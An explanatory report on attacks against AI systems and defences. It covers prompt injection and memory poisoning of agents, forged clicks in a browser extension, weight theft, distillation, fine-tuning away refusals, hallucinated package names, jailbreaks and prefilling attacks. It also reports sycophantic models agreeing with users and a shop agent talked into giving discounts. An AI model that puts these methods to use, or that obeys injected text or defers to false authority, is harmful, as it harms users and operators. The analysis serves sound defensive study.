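In an interview for The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argued that the new element in the hack was the victim's AI rather than the attacker's. The other steps were a poisoned software package, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission. "None of it required a model", Segal said. Segal also called the hack the first large incident to publicly raise the question of what hackers can do with a company's own AI tools.

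That is a fair reading of the published sequence, but it leaves open what the tool did. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Binance as listing "compromised internal AI tooling" among the techniques, with no mention of hidden instructions. The hackers may simply have given the tool orders from an employee's computer. If so, this was not a prompt injection, and a defence that scans documents for hostile text would have found nothing. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which suggests that the tool let one engineer's computer reach machines it shouldn't have.

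### Forged clicks and false memories in July 2026

Constantin counted four published attacks on AI agents in about ten days of July 2026. One, by Manifold Security, involved Claude for Chrome, an Anthropic extension that lets its Claude model operate a user's browser.

In May, Anthropic had partly fixed an earlier flaw by limiting outside code to starting one of nine fixed tasks, so it could no longer give Claude arbitrary text. Three of those tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the extension still started a task whenever it detected a click on a certain button, without checking whether a person had clicked, so another extension with access to Claude's website could forge the click.

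By default, Claude then showed an approval box before it read anything, and Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10. For users who had switched on "Act without asking", the task ran silently, and Manifold rated the flaw 9.6. The Hacker News examined the release current in early July and confirmed that the flaw was still there, and there was no patch as of 14 July. To steal the contents, an attacker would still have needed a way to get them out, because the tasks were fixed and the attacker could not add an instruction to send the contents anywhere.

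Manifold classed the flaw as a form of prompt injection, though no hidden text was involved. It worked the same way with three different Claude models because the fault was in the extension, so better training would not have fixed it. The researchers say one line of code would. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (2025), Willison had predicted that the whole idea of such extensions was "fatally flawed and cannot be built safely". A bug with a one-line fix is weak evidence for that claim, and the lack of a comparable fix for mixing instructions with data is better evidence.

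Another attack from that month exploited an agent's memory. Personal agents such as OpenClaw keep notes about the user from one session to the next. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a single email could plant a false note. If the note said that a supplier had changed its bank account, for example, the agent might misdirect a payment weeks later, in a session that contained no hostile text.

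A similar attack on Gemini's memory had appeared in February 2025. Google rated the risk as low, partly because Gemini notified users when its memory changed. Zhang and colleagues therefore counted an attack as successful only if the agent stored the false memory, its reply gave the user no sign of this, and the memory influenced its actions in a later session. The attacker could send only one email and received no feedback from the target. A program called MemGhost, trained against a stand-in agent, wrote the emails.

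MemGhost succeeded in 49 of 56 test cases it had not trained on (87.5%) against OpenClaw running OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and in 40 of 56 (71.4%) against an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code software and its Sonnet 4.6 model. The two set-ups differed in both software and model, so the figures don't show which model is safer. They also measure how often a specially trained attacker could plant a working false memory, not the share of hostile emails that cause harm in ordinary use.

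MemGhost succeeded more often than each of seven earlier attack methods, so a developer who had tested an agent only against those seven would have reported a lower attack success rate.

### Training models to rank instructions

One defence is to train the model to give the developer's instructions priority over the user's, and the user's over anything in a document or a tool's output. During training, developers put a conflicting instruction in a document and reward the model for continuing with the user's task. This makes most injections less likely to work, and it doesn't limit what the agent can do. Adding a warning about injections to the model's standing instructions has much less effect. Training a model to be agreeable can weaken these priorities by making the model easier to mislead.

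The model only tends to follow the ranking, so the ranking lowers the average risk more reliably than the worst-case risk. Zhang and colleagues report that MemGhost remained effective against defences of this type and some that screened the input or restricted the surrounding system. A supplier's statement that its model "resists prompt injection" should therefore include a figure for how well it resists, a description of the attacks, and the number of attempts each attacker had.

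### Screening the material an agent reads

A filter examines text before the model sees it and blocks anything that looks like an injection. Suppose the hospital's filter catches 95% of hostile letters and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones. If 50 of the year's 73,000 letters are hostile, the filter catches about 47 of them and raises about 730 false alarms. Staff reviewing the flagged letters would find roughly fifteen harmless ones for every hostile one, and might stop checking carefully. A less sensitive filter would raise fewer false alarms but let more hostile letters through.

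Even companies that sell filters don't rely on them alone. In *Deliverance AI's CEO says no agent platform can stop every hijacking* (Constantin, 2026), Mick McNeil, the head of Deliverance AI, says "no vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection". The company screens content for banks and other regulated firms, and its platform blocks requests if a safety check is down. The platform also limits each agent to tools an administrator has approved. McNeil's admission is credible because it goes against his company's commercial interest. But when Constantin asked what had led to a human approval or a stop in a live system, McNeil said the company does not discuss individual customers' operations.

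Blocking the route through which data leaks can be more reliable than recognising hostile text. According to *Trust No AI*, Amazon fixed a leak in a different product, Q for Business, by no longer displaying links. This works however an attacker words an instruction, because it doesn't depend on a model's judgement, but users lose legitimate links too.

### Asking a person to confirm

Confirmation works only if the person can see what will happen. In the 2024 Copilot attack, the final step was the user's click on a link, but the user couldn't see the data hidden in it. With Claude for Chrome, the user had to approve a request before a forged click could lead to access to their mail, but the request would look like one of the extension's normal tasks. A useful confirmation would show which account the agent will read, what it will send and to whom, and what started the task.

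Ordinary software should produce that message, since a model under an attacker's influence may describe its own actions misleadingly. A separate program should likewise list every new note in the agent's memory and the email it came from, so that a false memory is visible even if the agent leaves it out of its reply. Users may still ignore the list, particularly when an agent works through an inbox on a schedule while they are away.

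### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

The most thorough defence is meant to restore the separation that databases have, so that the action depends only on $s$ and $u$. One model plans the steps from the user's request and never receives the untrusted document. A second model reads the document but has no tools and can only return values in a fixed form. Ordinary code checks these values and passes them to the tools.

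In the hospital, the second model could return a patient number, a diagnosis, a drug and a dose. The hidden request for another patient's record would have no effect, because the plan contains no such step and the form has no field for it. The code could also limit lookups to the patient named in the referral, and emails to the practice's address on file.

This protects the choice of action better than the values used in it. A letter can still contain a false diagnosis or ten times the right dose, and the assistant will copy the error into the draft. The hospital would need to check the dose against the accepted range, and a doctor would have to read the original letter.

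The design also rules out some work people want agents to do. If a user asks an agent to do whatever an email requests, nobody can write the plan before the agent has read the email. The developer can allow a short list of harmless responses, such as proposing a meeting time, and require confirmation for the rest. Anthropic's nine fixed tasks partly followed this approach. They stopped outside code from controlling Claude's words, but the forged click could still determine which task ran and when.

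Memory needs the same separation. If an agent saves a sentence from an attacker's email and later loads it among its trusted notes, it will treat the attacker's text as trusted. The software would have to store the source with each note and keep treating notes from untrusted sources as untrusted in every later session.

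## Tracing a stolen model to the loss of its safeguards

Filters, confirmation boxes and fixed plans protect an agent only while an attacker has to go through the operator's software. Someone who copies the model onto another computer leaves most of that software behind. How much protection remains depends on where the builders put the safeguards.

### Which safeguards a copy keeps

Trained refusals are in the model's weights, while the developer runs filters, monitors customers' use and bans abusive accounts through its own servers. Other safeguards are decisions an organisation can make, such as releasing a model to a few trusted users first or recalling it when something goes wrong.

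Outsiders can steal three things. They can copy the weights, or they can collect a model's answers and train another model to imitate them, which is called distillation. They can also obtain source code, filter settings and other details, which do not give them a working copy but help them attack the original.

| Safeguard | Someone copies the weights | Someone imitates the answers | Someone leaks code or system details |
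|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The copy has them, but its holder can train them away | The imitation may or may not learn them | Still work, but are easier to study |
| Filters, monitoring and bans | Absent from the copy | Can hinder the collection of answers, but are absent from the imitation | Still work, but are easier to evade |
| Staged release and recall | No effect on the copy | No effect on the imitation | Still available |

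Safeguards around a model can also fail without a theft, because they cover only the routes to the model where someone has installed them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on its platforms for collecting human feedback. About 50,000 people had access, and outside vendors rather than Anthropic had vetted them. A developer that finds such a gap can close it, but it can't add filters to a stolen copy running on someone else's computer.

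### Training the refusals away

Someone who steals a model can continue training it. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and other researchers showed that a small amount of further training on harmful examples removed much of the safety behaviour of several models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo. Even harmless training data weakened the safety behaviour somewhat, partly because refusal training changes so little of the model. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, where the company could inspect the data, but a thief can train a stolen copy without anyone inspecting the data.

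Researchers have since tried to make safeguards harder to remove. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) cites SafeLM, a model that learned safe behaviour during pre-training and kept it through fine-tuning. In 2025, researchers at EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute instead removed texts about biological threats from the pre-training data. Their 6.9-billion-parameter models resisted deliberate retraining on up to 300 million tokens of such text, but could still use the missing information when someone supplied it in a prompt.

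Leaving knowledge out of a model is the more promising approach against theft, since a thief would have to teach the model that knowledge rather than uncover it. This works best for narrow subjects. A developer can't easily remove the knowledge needed to break into computers, for example, from a model sold for programming.

### How someone could steal the weights

RAND (2024), an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* and listed 38 ways of stealing weights. They fall into nine categories:

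- running unauthorised code on the developer's machines
- misusing existing passwords and other credentials
- breaking the access control system itself
- going round the main security system, for example through a less secure copy
- attacks specific to AI, including distillation
- unusual access to data or networks, such as eavesdropping
- physical access to the machines
- attacks through suppliers
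- bribing, blackmailing or planting employees

Strength in one category doesn't make up for weakness in another. A developer with excellent network security can still lose the weights to an employee, or to someone who plugs in a $180 USB cable that gives remote control of a computer.

RAND also defined five security levels according to the attackers each should stop. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

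| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication and access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights kept only on servers, and outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access through software that makes copying difficult, and two independent layers of security |
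| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, and four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, and eight independent layers |

RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024. The experts broadly agreed about the two lowest levels but not about the highest. Some thought SL3 would stop everyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top state operation. The levels are therefore based on informed opinion about which defences should work, not on test results.

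The limit on data leaving the building exploits the size of the weights, which can take up terabytes. Suppose a server sends its users 100,000 tokens of text a second. At about five bytes a token, it needs to send only 0.5 megabytes a second. If hardware enforces that limit, a thief copying two terabytes through the server would need

$$\frac{2 \times 10^{12}\ \text{bytes}}{5 \times 10^{5}\ \text{bytes per second}} = 4 \times 10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 46\ \text{days}$$

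even if no user received anything in that time. A thief who controlled 46 such servers could finish in a day, so the limit has to apply to the whole site. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about this measure. Some considered it extremely useful and cheap, and others said it would be ineffective and would badly disrupt legitimate work.

### Where the developers say they stand

Anthropic's current class of protections, introduced in May 2025, included limits on outgoing data. They were meant to stop criminals and ordinary insiders, but not states that specifically target the company. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated in October 2026, Anthropic still aims for models to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" at theft, and it plans to substantially harden its internal systems by July 2027. In May, the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to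 two years. By October, it had prototyped its main workflows under extreme security, though without matching physical controls, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

The roadmap doesn't claim that the company has reached a RAND security level. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company's latest safety policy names SL4 in its industry-wide recommendations. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommended SL2 to SL4, depending on a model's capabilities. Both are targets rather than descriptions of current security. A first version of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared in 2026, so engineers are still working out what the top level would require.

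Developers have good reason to keep some of this secret, and Anthropic's public roadmap leaves out details that would help attackers. But an outsider can't verify a phrase like "most attackers". An assessor should ask which attackers the developer has excluded, how many people can read the weights, and whether an outside team has tried to steal them.

### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download the weights. RAND cites this as an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time.

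The leak required no elaborate break-in because Meta had already sent the files to many people outside the company. The leaked weights were base models without safety post-training, so nobody had to remove refusals. Meta lost the organisational safeguards because it could no longer choose who had the model or take it back. Within weeks, hobbyists were running the smaller versions on laptops.

It is hard to establish how much harm the leak added. That July, Meta published Llama 2 for almost anyone to download, which made it largely pointless to guard copies of the older model. RAND mentions a second possible case, from January 2024, when the French company Mistral confirmed that a model had leaked and blamed an employee of an early customer. A developer that gives customers their own copies of a model therefore also depends on those customers' security.

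### Imitating a model from its answers

Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, doesn't require breaking into the developer's systems. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. TechInformed reported at the time that none of the three had responded publicly.

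Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described further campaigns by seven Chinese companies. The largest was Alibaba's, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July, or about 1.6 million a day if it ran throughout. Anthropic counted 12.1 million exchanges from DeepSeek in 14 days, or about 860,000 a day, more than half of Alibaba's rate. It also said that Moonshot had secretly passed its own customers' requests to Claude and kept some of the answers for training. Those requests contained confidential code and working passwords, so the campaign was also a security breach for Moonshot's customers.

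Anthropic attributes the campaigns with high confidence, but outsiders can't examine the account data and network records it used, and it competes with the companies it accuses. Distillation is less clearly theft than copying weights is, because Anthropic's own servers sent the answers to what looked like customers. Developers routinely distil their own models, and Fortune (2026) describes a long-running debate about where fraud begins. But Anthropic says these networks used stolen payment cards and login details, which is unauthorised access under any definition.

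Safeguards around a model can limit what an imitator learns from it, but the imitator may then turn to a less protected model. Zhipu, another of the accused companies, tried to collect answers about hacking from Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model. According to Anthropic, Fable's filters spoiled the attempt, and Zhipu's staff switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model because they judged the safeguards on those models to be weaker.

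### Whether the imitation learns to refuse

An imitator chooses weights $\phi$ that reproduce the original's answers to a set of collected questions:

$$\min_{\phi}\; \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(\phi;\; x_i,\; f(x_i))$$

Here $x_i$ is a question, $f(x_i)$ is the original model's answer, and $\ell$ is small when the imitation is likely to give the same answer. If all the questions are harmless, the sum contains no refusals, so every example trains the imitation to answer and none trains it to refuse a harmful request.

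In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) trained a Llama 3 model to imitate Meditron-7B, a medical model, using 25,000 of its harmless answers, at a cost of about $12. The imitation gave unsafe answers to 86% of 50 harmful prompts, compared with 66% for Meditron and 46% for the Llama model before the training. The training therefore damaged the Llama model's existing refusals. The result is weaker evidence on whether good safeguards carry over, because Meditron had so few to pass on.

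*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) found similar damage with better-guarded models. The researchers trained three small models to imitate larger ones from the same families on harmless instructions. On one test of harmful requests, the small Llama model complied with 12% before this training and 40% after it. On another, the small Gemma model's compliance rose from 16% to either 19% or 51%, depending only on how the researchers had formatted the training text. A company that distils its own model can therefore lose safeguards by accident, so it needs to test the small model separately.

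Other results are mixed. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), distilled models wrote toxic text nearly as rarely as ordinary instruction-trained models and leaked less private information, but they stereotyped people more. In *DART* (2026), a student model learned its teacher's reasoning but not its restraint. A teacher's hidden traits can sometimes pass to a student through unrelated data, as *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) describes, but the original experiments found this when the two models shared a base model, and a rival company's student usually wouldn't share one with its teacher.

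In February, Anthropic said illicit copies were "unlikely to retain those safeguards", and in September it said without qualification that the safeguards do not transfer. This is necessarily true of its filters and account bans. The experiments make it plausible for refusals too, but neither report includes a test of the accused companies' models. Those companies can also add their own refusals, so an assessor has to test the finished copy to find out what it refuses.

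### Rehearsing an attack on a copy

Stolen material can also endanger people who use the original model. Tallam (2025), in *Security-First AI*, distinguishes between attackers who know all of a model's inner workings, those who know some of them, and those who see only its answers. An attacker in the last group who steals the weights can then calculate which changes to an input will do the most damage.

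In the hospital example, each crafted letter had a 2% chance of producing a harmful order. A thief with a copy of the assistant can try 200 letters in private and will find at least one that works with probability

$$1 - 0.98^{200} \approx 0.98$$

The hospital then receives one letter instead of 200, so monitoring for repeated attempts detects nothing unusual. The letter may still fail, because the thief tested it without the hospital's filter and second model. A thief who also has the filter's code and settings can include the filter in the tests. Testing on an imitation of the model works less well than testing on a copy, much as stickers designed on stand-in models rarely fooled commercial cars.

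Technical know-how is harder to protect than a file of weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways of stealing methods for improving AI systems, and notes that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give some of these methods away. Such a leak could help someone build a comparable model that never had safeguards, though it removes none from the original.

### From theft to catastrophe

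A stolen model without refusals could lead to catastrophe only if it can do something dangerous that freely available models can't. Someone willing and able to use it for mass harm must also get hold of it and not be stopped by something else, such as a lack of equipment or a good defence.

The relevant quantity is the added risk:

$$\Delta R = P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{theft}) - P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{no theft})$$

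The theft of a very dangerous model might add little risk if the people using it could have done the same harm with a model they had downloaded legally.

The premise about capability is most plausible for models that developers withhold. Anthropic has never offered its Mythos models to the general public, and its chief executive, Amodei, argues that models of that class pose real risks to cybersecurity. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports on a stronger model that Anthropic has trained and tested only internally. These are a developer's own judgements about its products, but they do show which weights it most needs to protect.

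There is good evidence that people would misuse a stolen model, but less that they would use it to cause mass harm. Anthropic describes suspected Russian state hackers who targeted more than 20 organisations with Claude's help, and had AI agents rebuild their malicious software whenever security products detected it. They did this on Anthropic's own service, so much misuse requires no theft. If they had used a stolen copy, Anthropic would have had no chance to notice them and ban their accounts. The people able to steal weights may differ from those who would use them most destructively. A state might keep the model to itself, whereas a criminal gang that threatens to publish stolen data unless it is paid might release the weights to everyone.

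The remaining barriers depend on the kind of harm. In 2024, RAND put the cost of running a leading model at under half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief also needs enough specialised chips, which would stop many individuals but not a state or a large company. A biological attack also takes materials, a laboratory and practical skill. Anthropic found one researcher working on dangerous bird flu viruses who probably had access to samples of them, but the company's filters had confined the researcher to its weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help. Hacking requires no laboratory, so a stolen model could do harm sooner there, although defenders can use AI too.

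### Whether open models make theft unimportant

Critics of this argument reply that anyone can already download capable models and train away their refusals, so theft adds little. One can make the reply more exact. Let $g$ be the number of months between a developer finishing a model and somebody publishing weights that are equally capable, and let $a$ be the model's age in months when it is stolen. The theft gives the thief a head start of

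$$\max(0,\; g - a)$$

months. If $g$ is eight, stealing a ten-month-old model gains nothing, and stealing a two-month-old one gains six months. For a model that someone has already published, the reply is simply correct, and RAND agrees that there is no value in securing particular copies of it.

The reply is weakest for new, restricted and unreleased models. Six months may be long enough to do serious damage if defenders were relying on that time to repair their software. The models also have to be equally capable in the dangerous ability in question, since an open model could match a closed one at ordinary programming and still be much worse at finding security holes. The gap could grow if developers stop publishing the weights of their most dangerous models.

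The reply also takes the quality of open models as given, although some of it may come from distillation. Alibaba publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models, and Anthropic says that three recent generations of them were trained on Claude's answers. If so, distillation shortens $g$ and makes the next theft of weights look less important. Nobody outside these companies knows how much of the models' quality comes from Claude.

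The reply is right about catastrophe in the case of the hospital's assistant, since anyone can download a model with as much medical knowledge. But an attacker couldn't use a downloaded model to learn which letters the hospital's own assistant will misread.

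## Finding the safety faults that an attacker can use

Data poisoning, altered signs, hidden instructions and stolen weights all begin with an attacker's action. A system can also have faults that nobody planted. The last step in mapping the hospital's assistant was to ask which of those faults an outsider could trigger. For each one, a reviewer has to work out what in the design or training caused it, what harm it does without an attacker, what an attacker would gain from it, and which test would reveal it.

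### Package names that models invent

Programmers install packages of ready-made code from public registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript). Language models that write code sometimes name a package that nobody has published. If no attacker has registered the name, the installation fails and the programmer loses a few minutes. But anyone with an email address can register an unused name, and neither registry reviews first uploads, as Churilov (2026) points out in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*. An attacker can therefore publish malicious code under that name, and the code will run on the computer of the next person who installs the package.

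A model makes this mistake because it produces likely continuations of text, and a package name made of familiar parts can be likely even if the package doesn't exist. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen describes instructions for AI agents that included a command to run "react-codeshift", a package that had never existed. The name was apparently a blend of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. By January 2026, copies of the instructions had spread to 237 code repositories.

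For *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues collected 576,000 pieces of Python and JavaScript code from 16 models. The models named packages 2.23 million times, and 19.7% of those names were missing from the registries. On average, commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they named, and open models invented 21.7%. In April 2026, Churilov put the same prompts to five newer models, including one open model, and each invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of its packages. Smaller open models still do much worse. The eight tested in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), some with under 2 billion parameters, invented 24.7% of their Python packages on average. Adding retrieved reference material to the prompt cut this to 11.5%.

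An attacker needs an invented package name that models will repeat. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times for 43% of the prompts and never for 39%, so an attacker can find the names that recur by repeating prompts. Restricting the models to their likeliest words didn't reduce the number of invented names, probably because an invented name is often the likeliest continuation. Churilov also found 104 names that all five models invented. If the registry allows such a name, an attacker who registers it could reach customers of several AI companies.

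### How often a name must recur

Let $q$ be the share of answers to relevant questions that contain the name, and $N$ the number of such answers before the registry removes the package. Let $i$ be the share of mentions that lead to an install, $v$ the average value of an install to the attacker, and $c$ the attacker's cost per name. Registering the name pays if

$$N \times q \times i \times v > c \qquad\text{or}\qquad q > \frac{c}{N\,i\,v}$$

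Registration is free, so the main cost is finding the names. Churilov estimates that a search as large as the 2026 study costs about $1,160. Suppose it yields 50 names that the attacker can register, at about $23 each. Suppose also that models answer 10,000 relevant questions before the registry acts, and that one mention in ten leads to an install. The break-even point then depends on what an install is worth, which outsiders can only guess:

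| Average value of an install | Installs needed | Share of relevant answers that must contain the name |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 1 | 0.05% |
| $5 | 5 | 0.46% |
| $0.50 | 46 | 4.6% |
| $0.05 | 460 | 46% |

If each install is worth $5 to the attacker, the name has to appear in about one relevant answer in 220 for the attack to break even. A name that came back in all ten reruns would easily exceed that rate, as long as people keep asking the question that produces it. If each install is worth five cents, only the names that recur most often would be profitable.

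Across programming questions in general, any one name is much rarer. Churilov's 104 shared names came up 2,699 times in 199,840 answers, so each name appeared on average once in about 7,700 answers. At $5 an install, the attacker needs 46 mentions, which would take around 350,000 answers, not many for assistants with millions of users.

Download counts for packages registered under invented names vary widely. Eriksen registered react-codeshift as an empty package and, after the first day's automatic scans, counted 12 downloads in five days. Lanyado's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* reports over 30,000 downloads in three months for an empty package with another invented name. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* gives 15,000 for the same package and adds that it is unclear whether generated code led to them. Some large companies had also put that package's name in their own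 repositories.

Attackers have been slower to exploit invented package names than one would expect from the arithmetic. Of the 2,282 names that Churilov's models invented in April, somebody had registered 25 about six months later, and at least one of those contained malware. Perhaps an install is worth little to most attackers, or older tricks such as registering misspellings of popular packages are more profitable. But at least 23 package names that the models suggested had already hosted malware, which the registries had since removed.

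The fault is more dangerous when an agent can install what it names without asking for approval. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) studied download requests that gave a project's name but not its owner, so the model had to fill in the owner. Models invented the owner for 92% of recently popular projects. The researchers then placed their own instructions at addresses that coding assistants had made up, and the assistant fetched and followed them in 20% to 65% of trials.

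A missing package name can also come from a company's documentation. The News International's *AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour, researchers find* (2026) reports that researchers registered a name that documentation already pointed to. A Fortune 500 company's coding agent contacted their server in less than an hour. According to TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*, the researchers found unclaimed references on 120 domains.

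A reviewer can test a model for this fault by asking it many coding questions, several times each, and looking up every package name it suggests in the registry. The same lookup is a weak safeguard during installation, because an attacker may already have registered the made-up name. It is safer to install only approved packages, or at least to check who published a package and when.

### Working code with security holes

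A missing package produces an error message, but insecure code may run for years without any sign of a fault. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that imports documents from compressed archives. It handles ordinary archives correctly, but a specially made one can write files outside the program's folder. That hole may never do any harm without an attacker, but other holes cause accidents even without one. For example, if a program doesn't check who may see a medical record, a patient who mistypes a number may see somebody else's.

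Part of the cause is that people tell a coding agent what a program should do but seldom what it must prevent. Wu and colleagues tested agents under this condition with 450 tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities. The instructions never mentioned security, and hidden tests checked whether each program worked and whether it resisted a known attack. Six agents produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 had the highest rate of code that was both working and secure, but that rate was only 25.1%, so roughly two thirds or more of its working programs were open to attack. Giving an agent more turns did not make its code more secure.

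*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025), an older benchmark in which 11 models wrote 392 web applications, found a similar gap. The best model wrote a working program 60% of the time, but no model wrote one that was also secure more than 35% of the time, and attacks succeeded against about half of the working programs. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites another benchmark in which the best combination of agent and model wrote correct and secure code 23.8% of the time. These figures are good evidence that agents can become much better at writing code that works while still leaving many vulnerabilities in it. They don't show that security has got worse since 2025, because the tasks differ and Wu and colleagues deliberately chose hard ones.

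Agents also copy vulnerabilities from the code around them. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents identical tasks in real C and C++ projects and varied only whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. When that code was insecure, the share of secure answers was on average 35.4% lower. In a separate test, the agents wrote web applications next to unrelated ones, and the share was only 3.4% lower when the unrelated applications were insecure. Telling agents to be careful reduced the copying but did not stop it.

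When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review the vulnerable code they had just written, the agents identified the vulnerability in 69.9% of cases. Spracklen and colleagues found that three of the four models they tested could tell their own invented package names from real ones more than 75% of the time. A separate review by the same model is therefore worthwhile, although it would miss about three in ten vulnerabilities.

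An attacker can look for the kinds of security holes that popular models tend to leave in code, or add one insecure example to a shared project and wait for agents to copy it. Tests that only check whether a program works won't reveal either kind. A reviewer has to run attacks against the finished program and report the results separately from those tests.

### Training a model to agree

Developers often train a model on people's choices between pairs of answers. They first fit a reward $r$ to each answer so that the chance of people preferring answer $A$ to answer $B$ is $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$. They then use reinforcement learning to make high-reward answers more likely, with a setting $\beta$ that limits how far the model can move from its earlier behaviour. In the ideal case, training changes the odds of $A$ against $B$ as follows:

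$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)} \times e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the probability of an answer before this training and $\pi$ the probability after it. Suppose raters prefer a wrong answer that agrees with them to a right one that contradicts them 55% of the time. The difference in reward is then $\ln(0.55/0.45) \approx 0.2$. If $\beta$ is 0.05, training multiplies the odds of the agreeing answer by $e^{4}$, or about 55. A slight bias among raters can therefore turn a model that gave each answer half the time into one that gives the agreeing answer 98% of the time.

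Researchers call the habit sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) documented it in five AI assistants and found that people sometimes preferred a convincingly written sycophantic answer to a correct one. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model, without any attacker's involvement, had become flattering and had encouraged impulsive actions. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened other signals that kept sycophancy in check.

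An attacker can exploit the habit by pretending to have authority, for example as an administrator. In 2025, Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its office, and staff talked it into giving discounts. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree. Later that year, journalists at The Wall Street Journal tested a similar shop and used a forged record of a board decision to get its goods for free. These cases don't prove that approval training was the cause, since any model has trouble telling from text alone who wrote it.

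A reviewer can test whether an assistant defers to a user's opinion by asking the same factual question with and without a stated opinion, and counting how often the answer changes. To test whether it defers to claimed authority, the reviewer can send a hospital's AI assistant two copies of a letter, one of which adds that a senior pharmacist has approved the dose. The assistant should draft the same medication order from both copies, unless other software has confirmed the approval.

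### Refusals that conflict with other training

Developers train chatbots both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and these goals can conflict. *Jailbroken* (2023), by Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt, identified two weaknesses in this training. In the first, competing objectives, an attacker words a harmful request so that refusing it would break another instruction the model has learned to follow. In the second, mismatched generalisation, the request takes a form, such as an unusual encoding, that the model understands from pre-training but that refusal training didn't cover. Attacks using these weaknesses succeeded on every request in a set that developers had used to test their models. The models included GPT-4 and an early version of Claude, so the success rates are out of date, but developers still have to balance helpfulness against refusal.

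Both weaknesses also cause accidents. A model that has learned to react to certain words may refuse to explain how to "kill" a frozen computer program. A user writing in a language that refusal training barely covered may get dangerous advice that the model would have withheld in English.

Another weakness concerns where in an answer the refusal happens. A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole answer $y$ to a request $x$ is a product:

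$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x,\, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Training can make a harmful answer very unlikely by changing only the probabilities of the first few tokens, so that the model almost always opens with an apology. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Xiangyu Qi, Ashwinee Panda and colleagues found that safety training had largely worked this way in Llama 2 and Gemma models. When they supplied the first few tokens of a harmful answer, a Llama 2 model that had refused almost every harmful request completed more than 40% of the answers.

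Suppose a model starts to comply with one harmful request in 1,000, and finishes the answer 90% of the time once it has started. A tester who sends ordinary harmful requests will measure a failure rate of 0.09%, but an attacker who can write the opening words of the model's answer can get a harmful answer 90% of the time. Anyone with a copy of the weights can write those opening words, and some online services have offered this as a feature.

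Without an attacker, the main danger is fine-tuning on harmless data, which can weaken refusals by changing how answers begin. Qi, Panda and colleagues trained a model on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, and this reduced the rate at which it completed harmful answers to under 5%. A reviewer can test for the same weakness by writing the first 5, 10 or 40 tokens of a harmful answer for the model and measuring how often it returns to refusing.

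### Permissions that exceed the task

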